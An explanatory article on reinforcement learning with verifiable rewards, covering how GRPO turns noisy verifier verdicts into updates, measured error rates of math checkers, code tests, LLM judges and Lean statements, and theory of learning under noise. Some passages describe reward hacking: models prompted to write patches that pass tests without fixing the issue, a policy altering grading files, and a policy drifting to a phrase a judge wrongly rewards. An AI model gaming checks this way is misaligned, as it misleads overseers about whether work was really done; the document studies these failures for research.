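# Training reasoning models with noisy rewards and wrong labels

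## How a reward becomes a lesson, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the attempts marked right more likely in future. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where the program can check attempts against an expected result or a set of test cases. The marks are sometimes wrong. A checker can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, or accept code with a bug that no test triggers.

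The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe. Earlier methods scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The Tulu recipe replaced the reward model with a simple function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous. One of its models, trained this way without any human-written reasoning to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Those figures are pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, which is the chance that a single attempt is correct. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

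Most research on faulty rewards has used models much smaller than the leading ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 such studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### From attempts to an update

In each training step, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a problem and writes a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts with reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step. A verifier, the program or model that decides on rewards, then compares each rollout with a reference answer, or label, and returns 1 or 0. The reference is the expected result in mathematics and usually a set of tests in programming.

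A reward of 1 means little by itself, since it could mark a triumph on a hard problem or a routine success on an easy one. The algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict the reward that the policy will probably earn. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network and uses the average reward of the group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

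Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The numerator measures how far the rollout's reward is above or below its group's average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. Some variants, including the one in *VERPO* (2026), skip the division, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake in the middle, the update reinforces the mistake as much as the correct steps around it.

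Two further devices limit how far an update moves the policy, though the rewards still set the direction. Ratio clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the rollout. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen reference model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the reference is the model before training. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

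### A group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem and three are correct. A perfect verifier returns three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77.

Now suppose the verifier accepts one wrong answer and rejects one correct answer. The group still contains three 1s and five 0s, so the two advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. But a wrong answer now gets +1.29 and is reinforced as strongly as an accepted correct answer, while the rejected correct answer gets −0.77. The group's average reward and spread are also unchanged, so neither can be used to detect the errors.

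A single verifier error also changes the advantages of the other rollouts, because it moves the average. If the verifier's only error is to accept one wrong answer, four of the eight rollouts earn a reward. The advantages of the three correct rollouts then drop from +1.29 to +1.00, and the wrong one also gets +1.00. If the verifier instead rejects one correct answer, the other two correct rollouts rise to +1.73 and the rejected one gets −0.58.

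| Rollouts accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each refused rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none accepted, or 0 | none refused, or 0 |

If p is the share of a group's rollouts that the verifier accepts, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rollouts with the rarer verdict therefore each get an advantage of larger magnitude.

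When all eight rewards are the same, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common on hard problems. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book about such training runs, Verma (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for which about 70% of training steps consisted entirely of failed groups. The run seemed to be making so little progress that Verma drafted the order to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. An earlier run on a task beyond its model's reach received zero reward for 156 steps and never learned anything. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit mathematically, showing that if the policy has no chance of solving a problem, training has no correct answers to reinforce. The paper connects this with earlier findings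 that RLVR mainly raises pass@1, while pass@k for large k can fall.

DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more problems until mixed groups fill the batch. In its experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this filter was the last of several additions and raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. However, the filter relies on the verifier. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier produces no update. But if the verifier mistakenly accepts one, the group counts as mixed and passes the filter, and the accepted wrong answer gets +2.65, about twice what a correct answer got in the first example. Similarly, if all eight answers are correct and the verifier rejects one, the rejected answer gets −2.65.

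### Where wrong verdicts come from

Some errors are already in the data. A reference answer may be wrong, or may list only one solution when the problem has two. A single wrong answer can cause both false negatives and false positives. If the true answer is 42 but the key lists 24, the verifier rejects every correct rollout and rewards any that reaches 24.

Other errors arise between the rollout and the comparison. The verifier has to find the final answer in free text, and the rules for doing so are often crude. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the Tulu recipe took the last number in the response. One of Verma's models used its full limit of 512 tokens on reasoning and never reached its answer, so the extraction rule took a number from the middle of the working. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Tulu developers found that looking for the answer in three formats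 instead of one could raise a model's reported score by up to 10 points, even though its mathematics was unchanged.

Once the verifier has an answer, it compares that answer with the reference. A program that compares text character by character will mark 1/2 wrong when the reference is 0.5. Verma recommends that the model put its answer in a marked box, that the verifier give no credit when the box is missing, and that a mathematics library compare the values. Under this rule a correct answer outside the box earns nothing, but a lenient rule that searches the whole text can reward a stray number. DAPO avoids most of the matching problem by rewriting questions so that every answer is an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. The sum is easy to check, but a solution with wrong values of a and b still passes if the errors cancel.

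Length limits cause a related error. Many set-ups cut off a rollout at a maximum length and penalize it, and DAPO notes that this can penalize sound reasoning for running long. It reports that its baseline rose from 30% to 36% on AIME with the cut-off rollouts excluded from the update.

The check itself may also be too weak. A function that should sort a list but deletes repeated values will pass every test and earn the full reward if none of the test lists contains a repeat. Where no exact test exists, developers often use a judge, a language model that reads the response and decides whether to accept it. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which some judges accepted a response containing only a colon. They add that a policy that can run code may alter the verifier if it has access to the grading files.

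### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, like the sorting function above. A false negative is a correct answer that earns none, like 1/2 against a reference of 0.5. "Correct" here means that the final answer is right, or that a program does what the task requires. Gupta and Joshi note that this definition is a choice. A developer who wants valid reasoning would also count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive.

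The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it refuses. Youden's index, written J, combines them:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.85. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.05, and J is the difference between those averages. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that decides by coin toss or accepts everything has a J of 0, because it rewards correct and wrong answers equally often. A negative J means that wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones, and Rad and colleagues tie the sign of J to whether training improves a policy or ruins it. J does not show which kind of error dominates. A verifier that rejects 30% of correct answers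 and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.7, as does one that accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones.

J also doesn't measure whether errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a grading server loses one verdict in fifty, regardless of what the rollout contains, and records a zero. Correct answers then miss their reward 2% of the time, and the policy can't change that rate by writing differently. A systematic error depends on the question or on some feature of the response. Both running examples are systematic, because the text-matching program rejects the answer 1/2 every time and the thin tests pass every sorting function that drops repeats.

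A trigger is a feature of a response that makes the verifier err. To study triggers in a controlled setting, Egashira and colleagues took an arithmetic task with a reliable verifier and added faults to the verifier, such as accepting any response that contains a certain word or rejecting correct answers that use a certain formatting mark. Because they still had the reliable verifier, they could track both the oracle reward, which a perfect verifier would have given, and the reward the policy actually earned, which is the only one visible in ordinary training.

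### Why this differs from ordinary label noise

Machine learning researchers have long studied wrong labels, mostly in classification, where a model learns to sort fixed examples into categories. *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023), a survey from that field, distinguishes label noise that affects all classes equally from noise that depends on the class. In both cases, the errors are in the dataset before training starts, and their number stays the same throughout. If a hundred cat photographs are labeled "dog", all hundred push the model toward the wrong answer each time it goes through the data.

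Under RLVR the policy generates its own training examples, so a wrong label is reinforced only if some rollout matches it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* on this difference, calling a wrong label inactive if the policy cannot produce it and active if it can. In the earlier example, the key has 24 in place of 42. If no rollout ends in 24, the verifier rejects all eight, the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If one rollout does end in 24, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and any rollout that reached 42 gets −0.38. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework designed to need little labelled data, starts from the same premise and uses the policy's rollouts to look for suspect labels.

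Yang and colleagues define "inactive" as a probability of exactly zero, which is stricter than practice requires, since a language model gives nearly every string some tiny chance. A wrong label matters only when the wrong answer appears in the sample. An answer that the policy gives 5% of the time appears in about a third of groups of eight and more than half of groups of sixteen. The same label can therefore be inactive in one pass through the data and active in the next.

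Unlike in a fixed dataset, the frequency of systematic errors can change as the policy changes. Suppose a judge accepts any response that opens with a particular phrase, and one rollout in a group of eight uses it while the other seven fail. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, so the phrase becomes more likely and appears more often in later groups. Eventually all eight rollouts may open with the phrase and earn a reward. The advantages then fall to zero, and the rewards do not push the policy back towards solving the problem. The frequency of false negatives can also change, usually with less harm. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 1/2 can learn to write 0.5. A mistake in the answer key is also systematic, since it affects the same question every time, but the policy does not affect which questions it receives.

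## How often verifiers and answer keys are wrong

Published error rates for verifiers range from below 1% to more than 50%, partly because researchers count different things. Some report the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects. Others report the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, or the share of tasks with a faulty test or problem statement. A dataset can contain many flawed tasks and still give mostly correct rewards, because a faulty test or wrong label affects the reward only when a rollout produces an answer that it misgrades.

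### Mathematical answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured false negatives without asking anyone to grade answers. It rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a final period or using an equivalent fraction. Each rewrite is still correct, so a checker that rejects one has made an error. Of the 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 came from public mathematics datasets, and the rest were synthetic, to cover rarer forms such as intervals.

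Four checker setups accepted very different shares of the equivalent rewrites. A program descended from the DeepSeekMath checker, which tidies up the text before comparing it, accepted 95.2%. Math-Verify, a widely used Hugging Face library, accepted 79.9% with its default settings, which expect formulas in LaTeX, and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. The last checker, which compares text, then numbers, then algebraic forms, accepted 87.3%. It crashed or timed out on the other 12.7% but never rejected a rewrite it managed to process. If a training run gives zero reward after a crash, the effect on the policy is the same as a rejection.

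Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings, and even a period after the answer could cause one. Difficult mathematics caused few of the checkers' failures. The exact ranking of the checkers is less certain. Xin scored each one only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle. Without the synthetic answers, scores ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, with the fourth checker slightly ahead.

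Xin also tested wrong answers that differ from the reference by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The fourth ignores differences of up to 0.01%, so it rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. This fault would never appear on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999.

Real models do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, so these percentages are not error rates for a training run. In a follow-up study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) collected 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with four sets of matching rules. Switching between sets changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, because most of the model's answers were cleanly written and easy to find.

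Other studies have measured errors on models' own answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that such checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. A project called TinyV found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, but this is a share of rejections, whereas the earlier figures are shares of correct answers.

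### Unit tests for code

Wrong programs can pass tests that cover too few cases. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, altered those inputs automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of the reference solution. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k.

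One faulty program was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The original tests happened to miss this error. HumanEval's reference solutions also had faults, and Gupta and Joshi put the share of wrong ones at 11%.

Correct programs sometimes fail extended tests. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of these programs were wrong.

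Tests reject correct programs when they check for something the task doesn't require. This is a particular problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in an existing codebase. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

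In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not specify. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI selected tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks. Still, the flawed tasks it found, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark on their own. These flaws remained after an earlier review in which three experts checked each task.

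The same benchmark also has tests that are too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches (code changes) that pass the tests without solving the issue. A patch counted only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when both were run. One model succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger one on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternative fixes. If only differences on inputs that the issue mentions count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. All of these rates come from models that were asked to get past the tests, and an ordinary policy may write such patches much less often.

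Rajan checked how often tests had rewarded wrong work in data that developers had used to train coding models. Every patch in the SWE-smith collection had passed its task's tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes and found that 60.7% behaved differently on some input and 19.4% differed on a case that the issue describes. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. It judged most of the other differences on described cases to be harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting. The same kind of audit judged 5.4% of patches in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces to be wrong. No person labeled these cases, and the SWE-smith share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewing model.

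The rule for confirming an error can affect the measured error rate even more. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. The TestJack audit rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it used different models and attempts as well as its own rule.

### Language models as judges

Language model judges are more flexible than matching rules but also accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in the MATH-500 study where the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers, a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J was therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge.

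A judge can do much better on simple comparisons. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model was given the problem, the reference answer and a candidate answer in each of 114 constructed MATH-500 cases. Its only error was accepting an empty answer. But 90 of the candidates were exact copies of the reference answer, clearly different answers or blanks, and only 18 tested whether the judge could recognize the same answer in different notation or spacing.

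Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named VerifyBench, test judges on harder material. In the one by Yan and colleagues, judges compare responses with a reference answer. On its hard items, general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy, while the best systems lose about 8. The other, by Li and colleagues, compares verifiers across subjects and finds that models trained for verification are more accurate than general-purpose ones but reject some valid variants of an answer. Gupta and Joshi, who summarize both benchmarks, note that when verifiers disagree about a response, it is usually wrong, which suggests that judges tend to accept too many responses.

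### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that the kernel accepts almost certainly proves the formal statement. But the kernel cannot check whether that statement means the same as the original problem, and most errors are made when translating the problem into Lean.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives examples of errors from five widely used benchmarks. One statement omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, without which the theorem is false. Another problem requires an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version includes only the inequality. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so an ordinary-looking formula can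 mean something different in Lean.

Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Many warnings are harmless and the versions share problems, so this count is not an error rate. A program proved that 398 of the warnings pointed to real defects. Half of those were one type of defect in ProverBench. Its files declare statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

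Audits of single collections give clearer error rates. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of the 371 Lean 4 statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Careful work by experts lowers the rate but does not eliminate mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. Language models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and the researchers confirmed and fixed them.

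The effect on training depends on the kind of mistake. If a statement is false, every rollout fails and the policy learns nothing from it. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one proving model solved three of them and another solved two. Neither model had solved any before the corrections. If a statement is weaker than intended, the kernel accepts proofs of the weaker statement, and the policy is rewarded without solving the original problem.

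The rates below have different denominators, so they indicate the direction of error better than they rank the verifiers.

| Verifier | Usual error | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, on rewritten reference answers | Rejects correct answers | 4.8% to 46.2% of equivalent rewrites not accepted | Xin |
| Rule-based checker, on MATH-500 | Rejects correct answers | 10.4% of correct answers rejected, no wrong ones accepted | Gupta and Joshi |
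| Language-model judge, on MATH-500 | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% of wrong answers accepted, 16.2% of correct ones rejected | Gupta and Joshi |
| Tests, in hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | Rejects correct programs | 59.4% of 138 tasks flawed | OpenAI |
| Tests, in three training sets for coding models | Accepts wrong programs | 2.3% to 6.9% of the passing patches examined were wrong | Rajan |
| Lean statements, in ProofNet | Either | 31.8% of statements flawed | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* |

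### Errors cluster

An average error rate does not show whether errors are spread evenly or fall on the same questions. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers, and all eight rollouts in each group are correct. If the errors are independent, 57% of groups contain at least one rejection, and the update makes the rejected answers less likely. If the errors cluster completely, the same 10% rate means the verifier rejects all eight answers on one question in ten and none on the others. All the rollouts in a group then get the same reward, so the update doesn't make any correct answer less likely.

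Xin measured clustering in the 24,998 groups from the small Qwen model. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors always occur together. A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation ρ among k verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 8 and ρ = 0.53, the result is 1.7, so eight verdicts on one question carry about as much information about the verifier's errors as two verdicts on separate questions. The correlation was about 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, but only 0.09 for stray whitespace and close to zero for answers with units. So the formatting faults that dominated Xin's first audit cluster less than some others.

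Part of this correlation may arise because the estimate pools easy and hard questions. A hard question can produce many errors in its group even if each error is independent of the others. Xin also inferred the errors for this estimate from rule-based verdicts rather than human labels.

Different judges make the same mistakes too, which limits the benefit of voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine language models from seven model families. For each item, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the same formula the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree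 on a wrong answer less than once. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

People often disagree about such sentences, so the task differs from comparing an answer with a reference. Kohli also found about two effective votes when the task was choosing the better of two responses, but did not test answer checking.

### Error rates change as the model improves

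Even if a verifier's two error rates stay fixed, the mix of errors changes during training. The verifier in the earlier example rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 20% of problems, 1,000 rollouts produce 20 false negatives and 40 false positives. If it solves 80%, they produce 80 false negatives and 10 false positives.

A verifier's error rate can also depend on which model wrote the solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics problems, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by the stronger model, its J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) could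 be no higher than 0.17.

Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A stronger model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues found fewer surface-level errors in more capable models, which supports this explanation.

False negatives depended more on the problem. Judges often worked out their own answer and compared the solution with it, so they rejected correct solutions when that answer was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of sampled correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

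This comparison is between different models, and no one has yet shown the same fall for a single policy during training. A reference answer should also make a judge less dependent on how convincing the reasoning looks. Rule-based checkers may drift in the other direction, since Huang and colleagues found that they reject more correct answers from stronger models, whose formatting varies more.

### What decides the direction of errors

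Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a verifier rejects too much or accepts too much depends more on what it checks and who wrote the check than on whether it is a rule or a judge. A check produces false negatives when it is stricter than the task and false positives when it is looser. The same verifier can do both. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has some tests that are too strict and others that are too loose.

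Both groups include exceptions to the usual pattern. The rule-based checker with the 0.01% tolerance accepts wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

People and models tend to write different kinds of faulty tests. People often leave out cases, as in HumanEval, or test for details of their own solution. Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behavior. Such a test also rejects the wrong patch, so it appears to work until someone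 runs it on the reference fix.

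## Why random errors mostly slow learning

Random errors weaken the learning signal, but as long as J is positive, the signal still points in the right direction on average over many groups. Rad and colleagues, who presented their theory at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. A few lines of algebra show the effect on speed, but the claim about where the policy ends up requires conditions that real training runs often do not meet.

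### From error rates to a learning signal

Take a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so that J is 0.7. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. One formula covers both cases, with a true reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

The false-positive rate adds the same constant to every rollout's expected reward, whatever the rollout's quality. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which includes that constant, so the constant cancels and only J times the true difference between rollouts remains.

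Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Under a perfect verifier the average reward is 0.1, so a correct answer scores 0.9 above average and a wrong one 0.1 below it. Under the noisy verifier the average reward is 0.27, and the two differences average 0.63 and 0.07. Both are 70% of their clean values, as they would be at any other accuracy. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact for variants of GRPO that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

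The policy can learn even when most rewards go to wrong answers. Of 1,000 rollouts on this problem, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. But a correct answer is still far more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so the average advantage of wrong answers is negative.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) derives the same factor for errors that affect a whole group at once. In the paper's main design, each group has probability f of having all its test results inverted. Inverting all the rewards leaves their spread unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. The average advantage is therefore (1 − f) − f, or 1 − 2f, times the clean one. This factor is J, because both error rates equal f.

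J describes only the average update, and two kinds of noise with the same J can differ in how much the updates vary. When f is 20%, a group keeps its correct advantages 80% of the time and gets reversed ones 20% of the time. In a second design, Plesner and colleagues decided separately at random for each group whether to turn passes into failures and whether to turn failures into passes. If each change has a 20% chance, the group keeps its correct advantages 64% of the time and gets reversed ones only 4% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, all rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Both designs average 60% of the clean signal, but the second has half the variance.

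### What the standard deviation adds

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and random errors change that too. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, and q the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout:

q = (1 − false-negative rate) − J × p

A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that in a large group the advantage gap, which is the average advantage of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is:

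advantage gap = J / σ

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is √(p(1 − p)). The table compares the two gaps for the verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1.

| Policy's accuracy | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the noisy verifier | Noisy gap as a share of the clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 17% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
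| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

When the model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, the signal is about 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier, as expected from J alone. At 10% accuracy, it is only 47% as strong. A perfect verifier gives few rewards on a hard question, so each carries a large advantage. False positives make rewards more common, which removes most of this boost.

Noise weakens the learning signal less when groups are small. With eight rollouts and 10% accuracy, 43% of groups contain no correct answer, so the policy learns nothing from them even with a perfect verifier. Averaged over all groups of eight, the noisy signal is about 60% of the clean one rather than 47%.

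### The equation of motion

Rad and colleagues turn the advantage gap into a prediction of how p changes during training. They describe the policy by the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the quantity that a gradient step moves directly. Each sampled wrong answer pushes the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and each correct answer pushes them by its advantage times −p. Wrong answers occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so the average push is −p(1 − p) times the advantage gap. A small change in the log-odds then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two steps together gives:

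dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here t counts training steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Every other factor on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns.
- If J is zero, p has no tendency to move in either direction. Individual updates still push it about at random, because each group is a small sample, and Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population.
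- If J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the policy learns in reverse.

The phrase "rate, not fate" is based on the result that, for any positive J, training reaches the same endpoint as with a perfect verifier on any problem that the policy can sometimes solve.

The equation also gives the slowdown from noise. At the same p, the learning speed under a noisy verifier divided by the speed under a perfect one is J × √(p(1 − p)) / σ, the ratio in the last column of the table. (The paper's formula for this ratio shows 1/J, which would make noisy training faster; 1/J is roughly the ratio of the training times.) Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. With equal error rates of 25%, this is right at 50% accuracy, but at 10% accuracy the policy learns only a third as fast as with a perfect verifier. For the verifier with a J of 0.7, going from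 10% to 90% accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many steps according to the equation, compared with the 1.4 times that 1/J suggests.

Problem difficulty affects learning speed at least as much as moderate noise does. With a perfect verifier, learning is fastest when the model's accuracy is 50%, and only about 22% as fast when it is 10%. If the verifier's false positive and false negative rates are equal, learning is still fastest at 50% accuracy, but its speed there is proportional to J.

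The full theory allows for several ways of being right or wrong, which Rad and colleagues call reasoning modes. It multiplies the speed of learning by a factor that reaches its maximum of 2 when one correct mode and one wrong mode account for nearly all answers. With one dominant correct mode and ten equally common wrong ones, the factor is 1.1, so learning is slower by almost half. If J is positive, the correct mode that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other correct ones, while the remaining wrong answers spread evenly over their modes. Random errors slow this process but do not change its outcome. A policy trained with a noisy but informative verifier should therefore lose variety among its correct solutions, just as one trained with a perfect verifier does.

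### Why false positives cost more on hard questions

A model can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J, because σ depends on which errors the verifiers make. For example, a strict verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.3, and so does a lenient one that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. The comparison below comes from the formula for the advantage gap, and Rad and colleagues do not report it.

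On a question that the policy solves 10% of the time, the strict verifier accepts 30 of 1,000 rollouts, all of them correct. The lenient verifier accepts 730, of which 100 are correct. Rewards from the strict verifier are rare, so σ is small (0.17) and the advantage gap is 1.76. For the lenient verifier, σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68, so the strict verifier's signal is about 2.6 times as strong.

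That ratio assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the strict verifier accepts nothing 78% of the time, and those groups teach the policy nothing. The exact gap for a finite group is:

advantage gap = J × (average standard deviation within a group) / (q(1 − q))

For groups of eight, this is 0.76 for the strict verifier and 0.60 for the lenient one, a ratio of about 1.3. If training discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, as DAPO does, the ratio per group used rises to about 5.4. But filling a batch with the strict verifier takes more than four times as many rollouts as with the lenient one.

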